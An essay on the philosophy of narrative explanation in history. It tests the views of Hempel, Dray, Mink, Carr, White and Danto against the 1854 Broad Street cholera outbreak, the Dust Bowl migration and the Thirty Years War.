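# Narrative explanation in history, and whether story form imposes coherence on events

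## The dispute over explaining events by telling a story

In a narrative explanation, a historian accounts for something such as a war or a famine by recounting, in order, the events that led up to it. Kuukkanen's *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, describes narrative as perhaps the most characteristic form of historical writing. Philosophers have argued since 1942 about whether narratives explain events. Some doubt that a story explains anything unless it is supported by general laws of the kind natural scientists look for. Others grant that stories give understanding of a sort, but deny that the events themselves have a story's opening, turning points and conclusion. If they are right, a history could mislead by its form even if every statement in it were accurate.

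### One outbreak told twice

A chronicle is a record of events in order of date, without a plot and without reference to what came later. A narrative joins selected events into a whole with a beginning, a middle and an end, and some philosophers add that it must link them as causes and effects. The cholera outbreak of 1854 around Broad Street, in the Soho district of London, is short enough to set down both ways. The physician John Snow investigated it at the time, and Snow's account of the investigations he conducted during and after the outbreak appeared in January 1855. A chronicle drawn from it, counting only the attacks of cholera that ended in death, runs like this:

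- 31 August 1854: 56 attacks, most of them late in the evening.
- 1 September: 143 attacks.
- 2 September: 116 attacks.
- 3 September: 54 attacks. Snow examines water from the Broad Street pump and finds little impurity in it.
- 7 September: Snow meets the Board of Guardians of St James's parish.
- 8 September: 12 attacks. The parish removes the handle of the pump.
- 9 September: 11 attacks.
- 10 September: 5 attacks.
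- 11 September: 5 attacks.
- 12 September: 1 attack.

Here are the same two weeks as a narrative. At the end of August 1854, cholera got into the well beneath the Broad Street pump, and within ten days it had struck down more than five hundred people in the nearby streets. Snow had argued since 1849 that the disease spread through drinking water. He questioned the families of the dead, found that most of the victims had drunk from the pump, and took his evidence to the parish. The parish removed the handle, and the epidemic ended.

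The 10 September entry could be deleted from the chronicle without affecting the other entries, but without the meeting with the parish, the narrative's account of the handle's removal no longer makes sense. The narrative has a central subject, Snow's pursuit of the pump, which determines what it includes, so it leaves out the daily counts and the disappointing water sample. The chronicle is selective too. It omits the weather, the births and the large study of south London's water that Snow had interrupted to come to Soho, but nobody had to decide what the chronicle was about before adding a line to it. The narrative also supplies causes, some openly and one through the word "and" in its last sentence. Its ending makes everything earlier a step towards the removal of the handle.

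The last "and" joins two true statements, and readers infer from it that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak. Snow was best placed to draw that conclusion, but he declined to, judging it "impossible to decide" whether the well was still infectious when the parish closed it. By then attacks had already fallen from 143 to 12 a day. More than three-quarters of the inhabitants had fled the worst streets in under six days, which left far fewer people to infect.

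The popular version of the story also contains factual errors. Brody and Rip (2000), writing with three colleagues in *The Lancet*, quote a typical modern telling in which Snow plots the deaths on a map, sees them cluster, and removes the handle himself. They show that Snow first exhibited a map on 4 December, nearly three months after the event, and that he suspected the pump because of a theory he already held. The same telling blames a polluted company supply for the outbreak, although the district's piped water came from a clean stretch of the Thames. A good chronicle would correct these errors. A taste for tidy discoveries may explain why these particular errors arose, but any kind of writing can contain mistakes. The ending with the pump handle is a better test of narrative as a form because its dates and facts are correct.

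### What a story would have to do to explain

Explaining an event here means saying why it happened, not just what came before it. Philosophers disagree about what such an explanation requires. A useful test, which Kuukkanen takes from the philosopher James Woodward, is to ask what would have happened if things had been different.

The test gives a mixed result when applied to the outbreak. Snow had strong evidence about what would have happened if people had not drunk from the pump. The workhouse in Poland Street, which had its own well, lost five of its 535 inmates. At the death rate of the surrounding streets, it would have lost more than a hundred. A brewery close to the pump employed over seventy men, who drank beer and, according to the owner, never drank the pump water. None of them died. A widow in Hampstead, miles from any other case, had a bottle of the water brought to her by cart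 because she liked the taste. She died, as did a niece who drank it while visiting. But Snow's figures cannot show whether the epidemic would have ended anyway if the parish had left the handle on. His account explains whom the cholera struck but not why it stopped, yet both parts of the short narrative read equally well, which shows that a story can satisfy readers without explaining the event.

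The philosopher Leon Goldstein held something close to the view that research does the explaining in history and narrative only presents the results. On that view, the comparisons explained the Broad Street deaths and the story merely reported the findings. Broad Street fits this view unusually well because anyone can state what needs explaining, some hundreds of deaths, without first telling a story. Historians often cannot state what they are explaining that way. Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), discusses a history of Andean travellers who crossed the Atlantic to plead their cases at the Spanish royal court. The book's thesis is that these journeys helped to build the early modern Habsburg empire. No traveller set out to do that, and no single voyage amounts to it, so what the book explains becomes apparent only once the historian has put the voyages in order. Paul Roth,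 the main current defender of narrative explanation, generalises the point and holds that what a narrative explains cannot be separated from the narrative. If so, the Woodward test cannot be applied until the story is in place. That is a difficulty for Goldstein's view, but it also removes an independent check on the story, which should concern Roth's side as well.

The distinction matters in practice because people copy what they take to be the lesson of a story. Brody and Rip see the legend of Snow the mapmaker echoed in public-health researchers who expect a computer map of cases to reveal a cause. The legend doesn't show that a map can fail to do this. Edmund Cooper, an engineer for London's sewer commission, mapped 316 of the Soho deaths in September 1854, before Snow had drawn any map, and noticed no particular concentration around the pump. The commission's chairman blamed filthy,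 undrained houses.

### Four charges against narrative

Critics of narrative often run together four complaints that call for different evidence.

One objection is that a teller who leaves out whatever does not fit makes events look more unified than they were. Of the 73 early deaths in the pump's own neighbourhood, Snow recorded 61 people who had drunk the water, six about whom he could learn nothing, and six whose acquaintances said they had not drunk it. He added that many people drank it and stayed well. The short narrative leaves all of this out. But selection cannot be a fault in itself, because every account selects. C. Behan McCullagh argued in *The Truth of Historical Narratives* (1987) that a narrative can be true if it fairly represents its central subject, which requires that it keep to chronological order, include the main changes, omit nothing whose absence would mislead, and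 hold to a consistent level of detail. By that standard, it is forgivable to omit the six people who reportedly had not drunk the water, since local public houses mixed it into spirits and small shops sold it as sherbet, so people could drink it without knowing. Leaving out the flight of the population is not forgivable. McCullagh's standard takes the central subject as given, however, so a critic can still ask who chose it.

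Closure is the ending that makes a story feel complete and settles what its earlier events meant. The complaint is that this meaning comes from where the teller stops. The Broad Street story can be told in three ways without a false sentence in any of them. If it ends on 8 September, it is a triumph of reason. If it ends with the scientific committee of the General Board of Health, the national body that looked into the epidemic, flatly rejecting the pump theory and blaming foul air, it is a defeat. If it continues to April 1855, it is a mystery solved by Henry Whitehead, a clergyman on the parish's inquiry committee. He learned that a baby at 40 Broad Street had fallen ill at the end of August and that her mother had emptied the washing water from her nappies into the house drain. Excavators found decayed brickwork in both the drain and the nearby well.

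Hayden White, the historian and theorist, pressed this complaint hardest. According to Lorenz, Berger and Brauch in *Narrativity and Historical Writing*, he argued that historians never base their plots on the facts, because plots need beginnings, middles and endings, and nobody can find these in reality or in the archives. Realists usually reply that historians work in public, sharing evidence and expecting colleagues to revise an account when a better argument comes along. That can refute the claim that the handle stopped the epidemic, but it is harder to see how it would choose between three endings that are all true.

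The charge of teleology is easily confused with the charge about closure. Teleology means presenting earlier events as if they were heading towards the known outcome, which affects how likely they seem to have been, whereas closure affects what they seem to have meant. When Snow examined the pump water on 3 September, he found so little wrong with it that he hesitated to draw a conclusion. A historian who starts from the outcome identifies the pump as the source in the first sentence, and Snow's hesitation shrinks to a short delay or disappears. A historian can commit one fault without the other, for example by telling of a triumph while keeping the reader aware, at each stage, that it might not have happened. Teleology therefore looks like a bad habit that story form encourages rather than one it makes unavoidable.

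The remaining charge is that a smooth account makes readers more confident than the evidence warrants. This is a psychological claim, so it has to be tested by giving people different accounts of the same events and measuring what they come to believe, not by analysing plots. The charge could hold even for entirely accurate narratives, and showing that readers are overconfident would not show that events lack a structure of their own.

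### Whether events already have the shape of a story

The imposition view holds that events have no beginnings, middles or ends until someone tells them as a story. As the philosopher Louis Mink put it, "stories are not lived but told".

The continuity view holds that human action already has a story-like structure, because people draw on the past they remember and act towards a goal, and that a historian's narrative extends this structure. The philosopher David Carr wrote in *Narrative and the Real World* (1986) that the structure "inheres in the events themselves".

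Mink's best argument was that certain things exist only in retrospect. A hope is unfulfilled, or a battle decisive, only in light of what followed. Alasdair MacIntyre, who defended a form of the continuity view, answered that people anticipate this backward look while they act, and Carr added that they constantly try to take the storyteller's position towards their own lives. Van den Akker sides with Mink, arguing that stories depend on the gap between the narrator, who knows an action's actual consequences, and the agent, who can only guess at them. The argument shows that the historian's story differs from any the agent could have told, but not that the agent had no story. On the evening of 7 September, Snow had already made an inquiry and had a purpose for the meeting, and it would be odd to say that a historian invented the connection between them.

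Carr's view is harder to apply to the cholera itself. An epidemic has no intentions, and nobody planned the fall from 143 attacks to one. Some philosophers respond that narrative structure lies in the causal connections between events, whether or not anyone intended those events. On this account, the sequence from contaminated drain to contaminated well to dead drinkers has a narrative structure of its own. It is doubtful that causal connections also supply an ending, since causes and effects continued in Soho after 12 September much as before.

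Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, opened the debate in 1942 with *The Function of General Laws in History*, which argued that any full explanation, in history as in physics, requires general laws. William Dray countered in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain actions by recovering the agent's reasons. Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) turned attention to narrative itself, particularly to sentences that describe an event by reference to a later one. Mink, in essays written between 1965 and the late 1970s, treated narrative as an instrument of thought for grasping many events together as one whole. In *Metahistory* (1973), White moved the discussion from logic to literature, arguing that historians give events a meaning by telling them as recognised kinds of story, which he called emplotment. Much of the argument then moved from philosophy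 departments to history and literature departments. Hempel's model is no longer the orthodox account, even for the natural sciences, but its decline did not settle the dispute in favour of narrative. Lorenz and colleagues quote Roth's 2017 remark that narrative explanations still exist in a "philosophical limbo". The question returns for forecasts written as histories, several of them about artificial intelligence, because the ending has to be invented and readers cannot yet check it against a record of events.

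## The Dust Bowl migration: Hempel on explanation by general laws

Drought and dust storms struck the southern Great Plains of the United States in the 1930s, and the worst-hit area became known as the Dust Bowl. Many farming families left for California. In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), Carl Hempel used their migration to illustrate a typical historical explanation. A historian might write that the farmers went because drought and sandstorms were making their lives precarious and because California seemed to offer something much better. Most readers would accept this very short story as an explanation. Hempel argued that it explains the migration only if an unstated general law connects the hardship with the leaving.

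Hempel had studied physics and mathematics as well as philosophy, and he spent the autumn of 1929 among the logical positivists in Vienna. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, they aimed to separate genuine questions from pseudo-questions that have no answer. Hempel brought a similar concern to history in his 1942 paper.

### The argument of 1942

Hempel granted that many historians care about particular events and do not go looking for laws. That describes their interests, and he thought it showed nothing about what their explanations need. Many things happen before any event, and a historian who picks out one of them as the cause is claiming more than that it came first. On Hempel's analysis, which follows David Hume's, the extra claim is that events of the one kind regularly go with events of the other. A statement of such a regularity is a general law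 if it is universal in form and if evidence could confirm or refute it. To explain an event is therefore to derive it from laws together with particular conditions:

- C1, C2, …, Cn: statements that certain conditions held at certain times and places
- L1, L2, …, Lm: general laws
- E: the statement that the event occurred, which follows logically from the C's and L's together

The evidence must also support the conditions and the laws reasonably well. Philosophers came to call this covering-law explanation. Hempel's model case was a car radiator that bursts on a cold night. Dray, in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law* (1957), the chapter of *Laws and Explanation in History* in which he attacks the theory, quotes it in full. Here it is beside the migration:

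| | The burst radiator | The migration |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions (C) | The car stood in the street all night. Its iron radiator was full of water and the lid was tight. The temperature fell from 39°F in the evening to 25°F in the morning, at normal air pressure. The radiator's material bursts at a known pressure. | Drought and sandstorms were making life on the farms precarious. California seemed to the farmers to offer much better living conditions. |
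| Laws (L) | Water freezes below 32°F at normal pressure. Below 39.2°F, the pressure of a confined mass of water rises as it cools, and rises again when it freezes. A further law gives the pressure for each temperature and volume. | "Populations will tend to migrate to regions which offer better living conditions." |
| Event (E) | The radiator cracked during the night. | The farmers migrated to California. |

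Hempel's explanation of the cracked radiator contains no law about radiators. Someone who knew the physics could work out that the radiator would crack without ever having heard of one bursting, but nobody could work out the Dust Bowl migration from the explanation Hempel gives for it.

### What is wrong with the migration law

If populations only "tend" to migrate, it does not follow that this one did. Removing "tend" makes the derivation valid but the law false, and the Dust Bowl itself is a counterexample. According to PBS's *Mass Exodus From the Plains*, three out of four farmers stayed on their land. Even in the countryside around Boise City, Oklahoma, where the population fell by 40 per cent, more people stayed than left. The law also fails to distinguish what a region offers from what people believe it offers. According to the University of Washington's account, the migrants found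 a shortage of work and low wages in California, and lived in tent camps or shacks built from scraps. Hempel admitted in 1942 that the law would be difficult to state accurately in a form that the evidence supported.

The conditions in Hempel's explanation are also doubtful. The counties of the actual Dust Bowl had few inhabitants and sent few people to California. Most of the migrants came from the eastern parts of Oklahoma and Texas and from nearby Arkansas and Missouri, where there was drought and economic depression but little dust. The economist Paul Taylor had called them refugees from "dust, drought, and protracted depression", and journalists who read him turned this into "Dust Bowl refugees". Hempel adopted the popular description. For most of these people, an explanation that cites sandstorms fails because the sandstorms happened somewhere else. Showing this required facts about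 where the migrants came from, not a better law of migration. The Library of Congress (2023) still described the dust as prompting migration to areas with better living conditions and labor markets.

### Sketches and probabilities

Hempel called most historians' explanations *explanation sketches*, more or less vague indications of the laws and conditions a historian thinks relevant, which further research has to fill out. A good sketch gives an investigator something to look for. In the migration case, that would be how bad conditions had to become, and for whom, before people moved. Hempel contrasted sketches with pseudo-explanations, such as an appeal to someone's mission in history, which no finding could support or count against. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the long essay where he answered his critics, he compared a causal claim with vague laws and conditions to a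 note that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as the location is narrowed.

An obvious objection is that historians rarely cite laws. Hempel held that they leave the laws unstated, as a cook does when saying that the butter melted because it was in a hot pan. He added that he had never meant the schema to describe how people write. Similarly, logicians' exact definition of a mathematical proof shows what makes published proofs sound, even though few of them satisfy it to the letter.

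Michael Scriven, another philosopher of science, objected that we can explain an event without knowing the laws behind it. Suppose your knee hits a table and an ink bottle tips over onto the carpet. You know at once why the carpet is stained, and a cave-dweller who had never heard of elasticity or inertia could know it with equal certainty. Hempel replied that "because" must mean more than "and then". He argued that the sequence of knock, tipped bottle and dripping ink explains the stain only if we assume that knocks of that sort generally have results of that sort. The cave-dweller's assumption might be wrong, just as a child who thinks that any dark liquid stains any cloth will expect a stain when ink falls on specially treated cloth.

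Hempel was right to distinguish "because" from "and then", and the distinction matters for narrative because so much of any story consists of "and then". His account of what makes the difference is less convincing, since people are often surer of a cause than of any law they could state. By 1965 Hempel had allowed for this, holding that a causal claim implies only that suitable laws exist, whether or not anyone can yet state them. That is much weaker than requiring laws that the evidence already supports, and historians can accept it without changing how they work.

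In the 1942 paper, Hempel also allowed "probability hypotheses" in place of universal laws, and in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) he set out inductive explanation as a mode separate from deductive explanation. A basic statistical law has the form p(G, F) = r, which means that in the long run a proportion r of the cases of kind F are also of kind G. For instance, the probability of rolling an ace with a slightly lopsided die might be 0.15. An explanation by such a law shows that the event was highly probable given the premises, but does not prove that it happened. Hempel regarded this as a complete explanation of its own type, and pointed out that some of the basic laws of quantum physics are statistical.

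Replacing "tend" with a statistical law would not explain why a particular family left the Dust Bowl. If a farming family in those conditions had a one in four chance of leaving, to match what happened, the law would make it probable that any given family stayed. It could explain why roughly a quarter of a large population left, provided that the families decided more or less independently and the figure also held for other droughts. A proportion taken from the Dust Bowl and applied only there restates the outcome, and Hempel insisted that a statistical law must cover possible cases as well as those already counted.

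### Explanation as prediction after the fact

If a historian had a complete explanation of the radiator type, anyone who knew the same conditions and laws beforehand could have predicted the event. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. They differ in whether a person starts with a known event and looks for the premises, or starts with the premises and derives the event.

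In 1965 Hempel still defended the claim that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction. He thought an explanation of why something happened must give good grounds for expecting it to happen. He was less sure of the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, and left it open. Doctors can predict measles from Koplik spots, small whitish marks inside the cheeks, but nobody would say that a patient developed a fever because of the spots.

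Scriven attacked Hempel's claim that any adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction. Only people who have had syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. Yet few people with syphilis develop it, so on the evidence the doctor should have predicted that this patient would not. Hempel answered that a necessary condition is not an explanation by itself, since nobody explains a man's winning the Irish sweepstakes by noting that he had bought a ticket. But buying a ticket does explain why he was able to win and a neighbour without a ticket was not, even though it doesn't explain why he won and other ticket-holders lost. Historians often want this kind of explanation. Drought may explain why people left one region and not another, even if it cannot explain why one family left and the family next door stayed.

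In another of Scriven's examples, a man kills his unfaithful wife, and people explain the killing by his jealousy. Their only evidence that he was jealous enough to kill is that he did. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and defended them. He argued that the outcome is evidence for one of the premises, and that this premise would have supported a prediction if anyone had known it earlier. His thesis therefore holds only as a claim about what someone with better knowledge could have predicted. A historian of the 1930s can infer from the departures that hardship had become severe enough to drive people out, but nobody making a forecast in 1930 could have made that inference.

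Anyone who narrates the future has to do without such help. If Hempel was right, a forecaster who writes that one event will lead to another must be able to state the conditions and general connections that make the later event likely, and must have evidence for them that does not depend on the story coming true. The forecaster also needs premises about what will not happen. Hempel noted that even astronomers who predict the position of Mars have to assume that no unexpected comet will strike it first. Even if every step meets Hempel's standard, a long story can be more likely false than true. A story of ten steps, each with a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it, has a probability of about 0.35. Arthur Danto would add that the forecaster also lacks some of the historian's descriptions, because historians often describe an event by what came after it.

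### Louis XIV and the law with one case

Dray begins his attack on covering laws with an example discussed by Patrick Gardiner, who defended them: Louis XIV died unpopular because he pursued policies detrimental to French national interests. A logician proposes that the law behind this explanation is that rulers become unpopular when they pursue policies detrimental to their subjects' interests. The historian objects that not just any harmful policies would have made Louis unpopular. Louis involved the country in foreign wars, persecuted religious minorities and maintained a parasitic court. The logician adds these details to the law. The historian then points out that the policies were obviously Louis's own and that he offered the people no bread and circuses to distract them, so the logician adds that too. By the time the historian runs out of reasonable objections, the law is that any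 people like the French in all these respects would dislike a ruler like Louis in all these respects, and it very probably has only one case.

Dray accepted that a historian who reasons from these conditions to unpopularity must, to be consistent, reason the same way if they ever recur. But he held that this commits the historian only to a principle of inference. An empirical law needs support from other cases, and here the evidence for the law may be the same as the evidence for the case. The logician can avoid this problem by making the law more general, like Hempel's statement about migration, but the more general the law becomes, the harder it is to think of anything it rules out. Adding "usually" does not help, because a law that people in such conditions usually leave is compatible with these people's staying, and Dray doubted that a law compatible with both outcomes could explain either.

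Hempel replied that the distinction between a law and a principle of inference makes no difference here, because saying that the inference is valid whenever the conditions occur amounts to saying that the result follows whenever they occur. If having only one instance disqualifies the law, it disqualifies the principle too. He agreed that some statements with only one instance are empty. "Anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly his circumstances, decides to invade Russia" only repeats that Hitler decided to invade Russia. But a detailed generalisation is not empty merely because the world happens to contain one instance of it. He also argued that explanations usually rest on several broader laws, each with many instances, from which the narrow law follows.

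Hempel is correct about the logic, but this doesn't answer Dray's complaint about evidence. An appeal to broader laws would answer it, and does in the case of the radiator. Nobody needs to have seen another radiator burst, because the laws about water have countless other instances. Dray had anticipated this reply. Even a historian who has a law for each contributing condition still needs a rule for when the conditions together become sufficient. Physicists have such a rule in the formula that gives the pressure of water at each temperature and volume. Historians have no formula for determining whether a war, a persecution and an expensive court are together enough to make a king unpopular. They weigh the factors and make a judgement, and when challenged they supply more detail about the case.

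Dray gives the better account of what historians do. But if the historian can appeal only to further details of the same case, the account leaves unclear how a critic who weighs those details differently could show that the historian is wrong.

### Who leaves, when and where

Similarly, Louis Mink objected that someone who knows there is a famine may be able to predict that people will migrate, but not who will leave, when they will go or where they will settle. Those are the things a historian of the migration writes about.

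Hempel generally answered such complaints by arguing that nobody explains an event in all its detail, in history or in physics. A complete description of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 would have to give the temperature of the lava at every point and an account of every animal caught in the disaster. People explain *that* something was the case, for instance that the eruption lasted so many hours. Hempel also recognised *partial* explanations, which account for less than they appear to. Sigmund Freud once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" on a sheet of notes in September, and he traced the slip to a wish that a patient due on 20 October had already come. Hempel observed that Freud's theory implies at most that a slip would express the wish in some way, not that it would take this form. A law about famine would explain a migration in the same partial sense.

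This answer is fair as far as logic goes, but the Dust Bowl shows why the missing detail matters. A law that people move to better conditions fits an exodus from eastern Oklahoma as well as one from the dust-stricken counties. An investigator who checked only whether the law held and whether people had moved would have found nothing wrong with the popular explanation, even though few of the migrants had seen the storms that supposedly drove them out. To find the mistake, the investigator would also have had to ask who left and from where.

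### What replaced the demand for laws

Most philosophers no longer require historical explanations to rest on general laws. Daniel Little, in *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), gives the usual reason, which is that social scientists have never found laws from which anyone could derive a war or a revolution. People act from self-interest, from principle, or because a neighbour did, and each of these generalisations is true of some people some of the time. Little thinks the social world does not contain the laws Hempel needed.

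He recommends looking instead for mechanisms, recurring processes that combine differently in different cases. His model is *Dynamics of Contention*, in which Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly trace processes such as competition and radicalisation in both the French Revolution and the South African freedom movement, but deny that any law of revolution covers both. On the Plains, one mechanism would be that crops failed, farmers missed loan payments, banks foreclosed and the farmers left. PBS reports that some farmers who wanted to stay had to go because banks foreclosed on their land. A 1922 fire-insurance map of Hooker, Oklahoma, in the middle of the Dust Bowl, shows two banks, which the Library of Congress thinks most likely held loans for many local farmers.

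This mechanism partly answers Mink's objection because it helps explain who left. It would affect families in debt but not those who owned their land outright. But Hempel's question still applies to every link. A bank may give a farmer more time, and a family without land may find work nearby, so the historian needs some idea of how often one step leads to the next. Little accepts that such explanations rely throughout on generalisations of this kind, which are soft and full of exceptions. Those who favour mechanisms therefore still rely on laws like Hempel's, though smaller and looser ones.

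James Woodward relaxes the requirement differently. On his account, a generalisation that does not hold everywhere can still explain an outcome if it would continue to hold under an intervention that changed the supposed cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. Debt helps to explain the departures if extending the farmers' loans would have kept more of them on their land, even if debt has no such effect in other places or periods.

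Considering interventions also resolves a puzzle that Hempel left open. The time t that a pendulum takes to complete a full swing depends on its length l and on the acceleration of gravity g, by the law t = 2π√(l/g). From a length of 100 centimetres one can derive a period of about two seconds, and from the period one can derive the length. Both derivations fit the schema, yet only the length seems to explain the period. Hempel questioned the suggestion that people control the period by changing the length and not the other way round, since anyone who changes the length also changes the period. But moving the pendulum to the Moon, where gravity is weaker, increases the period without changing the length. The schema does not capture this asymmetry, which is one reason why Hempel's model lost support in the philosophy of natural science too.

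Hempel's demand that explanations be testable has outlasted his demand for laws. In 1965 he required that explanatory hypotheses answer to evidence anyone can examine, and that people be ready to abandon them if the evidence goes against them. Explanations that cite mechanisms or interventions must still meet this requirement, which Dray's appeal to judgement lacked. A historian who says "because" claims more than that one thing followed another, and a critic can look for cases where the claimed cause should have made a visible difference. Historians can't rerun the 1930s with the farmers' loans extended, but they can compare places and families, as Snow compared the brewery workers with their neighbours.

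Comparison can help decide what caused the Dust Bowl migration, even though it cannot settle disputes between historians who agree on the facts but tell opposite stories about them. If dust had driven most of the migrants to California, most of them should have come from dusty places, but they did not. Dust may still have driven many people out of the dusty counties, which were so thinly settled that even heavy losses would have added little to the total. To find out, a historian would have to compare the share of people who left those counties with the share who left nearby counties that were equally poor and dry but less dusty.

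## The Thirty Years War: Danto on describing events by what came later

On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window. The nobles' revolt grew into a war that lasted until 1648. A historian can therefore write that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, which nobody could have known at the time. Danto built an account of historical knowledge on sentences like this, first in a 1962 article and then in his 1965 book.

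Danto called them narrative sentences. They refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. In another of his examples, which van den Akker discusses at length, Jones plants a rose that later wins a prize. "Jones was planting a prize-winning rose" describes the planting by referring to the later competition. A neighbour watching at the time could have seen that Jones was planting a rose, but not that it would win a prize.

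A later event can give an earlier one a new description without altering it, as the prize does for the planting. In much the same way, a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, even if he is asleep in another country. Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan, who starred in the film *Bedtime for Bonzo* in 1951. After Reagan became the 40th president in 1981, historians could truly say that a future president had starred in a film in 1951.

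Many descriptions refer to the future without being narrative sentences. "Jones is planting a rose" mentions a rose that may not exist yet, but it is true even if the plant dies. Danto called verbs like "planting" project verbs. In 1619, an observer could have reported that Frederick V, who ruled the Palatinate in western Germany, was trying to gain the crown of Bohemia. The observer could not have reported, as a historian later could, that Frederick was widening a conflict that would last thirty years. Carr's continuity view fits the observer's report better than the historian's, since Danto held that Frederick's actions owe their historical significance to consequences he never intended.

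### What the Ideal Chronicler lacks

Historians usually have too little evidence, but Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and immediately writes it all down. For 23 May 1618, the chronicle would include every word the nobles spoke, the height of the fall and the terror of the men who fell. It would not contain the sentence "The Thirty Years War began today", because the Chronicler does not know the future.

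The Chronicler has all the information about 1618 but could not tell from it how long the war would last, because that depended on what people did later, such as Sweden's decision to land an army in Germany in 1630 and France's to enter the war openly in 1635. Danto held that in 1618 a statement about the war's length was neither true nor false, so there was nothing yet for the Chronicler to know. Van den Akker thinks that such a statement is true or false, but that nobody can discover which until later.

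If the Chronicler also knew exact, deterministic laws of human behaviour, it could calculate the length of the war from the state of the world in 1618. Danto's argument therefore assumes that the future is open, or at least that no such laws are available. The weaker assumption is reasonable, since Hempel had trouble stating even one law of migration. Someone in 1618 might still have guessed that the war would last thirty years, but nobody could have called the guess correct until 1648.

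Mink, and later Roth, objected to the Chronicler itself. They argued that an observer can record everything that happens only if the past is a fixed stock of events already divided into units, and they denied that it is. It is unclear, for instance, whether the Chronicler should record the throwing of three men from a window as one event or three. Van den Akker answers that the Chronicler need only be a perfect witness. That is enough for Danto's purpose, because even a perfect witness in Prague could not have reported the start of a thirty-year war.

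According to *Danto's Dialectic*, Danto aimed to show that the conditions sceptics regard as barriers to historical knowledge, such as distance in time, are the ones that make it possible. But his argument also implies that nobody can ever describe a past event completely, because new events keep happening, and he admitted "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in how historians organise their narratives. This supports part of the complaint about closure.

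The philosopher David Weberman, quoted in First Things' *Changing past and realism*, offered a partial answer. Historians' interests determine which later events they mention, but not whether the earlier event stands in the stated relation to them. Ignoring the fact that peace came thirty years after the revolt in Prague does not make it false. This answer works as long as everyone agrees on what the later event is. But the fighting included a revolt in Bohemia and later interventions by Denmark, Sweden and France, and somebody has to decide to count all this as one war. A defender of the imposition view can accept Weberman's point about the dates and still say that these events form a single war only because the person telling the story grouped them together.

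### An explanation in three lines

Danto also proposed a minimal form for a narrative explanation:

1. x is F at time t1.
2. H happens to x at time t2.
3. x is G at time t3.

Lines 1 and 3 together state what needs explaining, which is a change in x from F to G. Line 2 explains the change. The fall of Frederick V fits the form:

1. In the summer of 1619, Frederick holds the Palatinate securely and is one of the seven princes who elect the emperor.
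2. He accepts the crown of Bohemia from the rebels, and in November 1620 the armies of the emperor and the Catholic League defeat his army at White Mountain, outside Prague.
3. By 1623 he is living in exile in The Hague, and the emperor has given his title of elector to the Duke of Bavaria.

This schema already has a beginning (Frederick's initial state), a middle (what happened to him) and an end (his final state). The end governs the choice of beginning. Countless things were true of Frederick in 1619, and line 1 mentions his lands and title because he later lost them. But the change happened whether or not anyone explained it. Critics can also use the schema to challenge a historian's selection of facts, since a fact belongs in the account only if it helps to state or explain the change.

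The schema requires a subject that lasts from beginning to end, though the subject need not be a person. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019), which draws on Danto and stresses such central subjects, is about historical explanation in the natural sciences. One of its examples is why the Hawaiian Islands lie in a line with the biggest at the eastern end. When the subject is a war, however, historians again face the difficulty of counting several conflicts as one.

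Hempel's radiator also fits the schema, with the overnight freeze as line 2. This suited Danto, who did not think narratives and general laws were in conflict.

### Flags in Monaco

Danto argued that a law covers an event only under a suitable description, which may not be the description that made someone ask for an explanation. Suppose a visitor to Monaco sees American flags hanging beside the local ones and wonders why. The people of Monaco are honouring Princess Grace, the American film star who married their ruling prince. This explanation relies on a rough law that citizens of a nation with a foreign-born sovereign will honour that person in some acceptable way on suitable occasions. The law covers the event if we describe it as citizens honouring a foreign-born sovereign, but not if we describe it as people hanging out American flags, because a banquet or a concert would also have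 satisfied the law.

On this view Hempel was right that explanations involve laws, but his critics were right that nobody could derive the details from them. A law helps a historian fill in line 2 of the schema. Anyone who finds a dent in a car knows that something must have hit it, but has to investigate to learn what. In a longer story, each step may fall under some law even though no law covers the whole. Rulers who lose decisive battles often lose territory, but no law connects accepting the crown of Bohemia with exile in The Hague. *Acts, Events, and Stories. On the History of Danto's Compatibilist Narrativism* describes Danto as holding that narrative explanation and explanation by laws are logically compatible but use incommensurable schemata, which means roughly that they don't conflict but neither can replace the other.

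Danto overstated the need for redescription. An explainer can keep the visitor's description and add the premise that the people of Monaco honour foreign-born royalty by displaying the flag of the royal's native country. The American flags then follow from the law and the added premise. But someone has to find out separately that the premise is true of Monaco, because it doesn't follow from the law. Mink's complaint about famine and migration was based on the same point. He held that every event may be predictable under one description and unpredictable under others.

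### Began, and was bound to

Referring to a later event does not make that event inevitable, so a historian can choose the beginning with the end in view without being guilty of teleology. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" implies that a war started in that year and lasted for thirty, but nothing about how likely this was at the start. If someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and gets ten heads in a row, starting with the fifth toss, then a run of ten heads began with the fifth toss, even though the chance of nine more heads was then 1 in 512.

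The further claim that Europe was bound to fight for thirty years needs its own evidence. The emperor made peace with Denmark in 1629 and with most of the German Protestant princes in 1635. A historian who thinks the war's length was already fixed in 1618 has to explain why neither peace could have ended the fighting, and the date of the final settlement does not help explain that.

Even a careful historian can easily slide from describing an event by its outcome to writing as if that outcome were already fixed. Raul Hilberg wrote in *The Destruction of the European Jews* that when a German civil servant first put a definition of "non-Aryan" into an ordinance, early in 1933, "the fate of European Jewry was sealed". Roth rewords this, "somewhat more prosaically", as the narrative sentence "The Holocaust began in 1933". The rewording also changes the claim. Someone could agree that the ordinance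 was the first step in a process that ended in mass murder and still deny that the murder was by then unavoidable, so Roth's sentence is more defensible.

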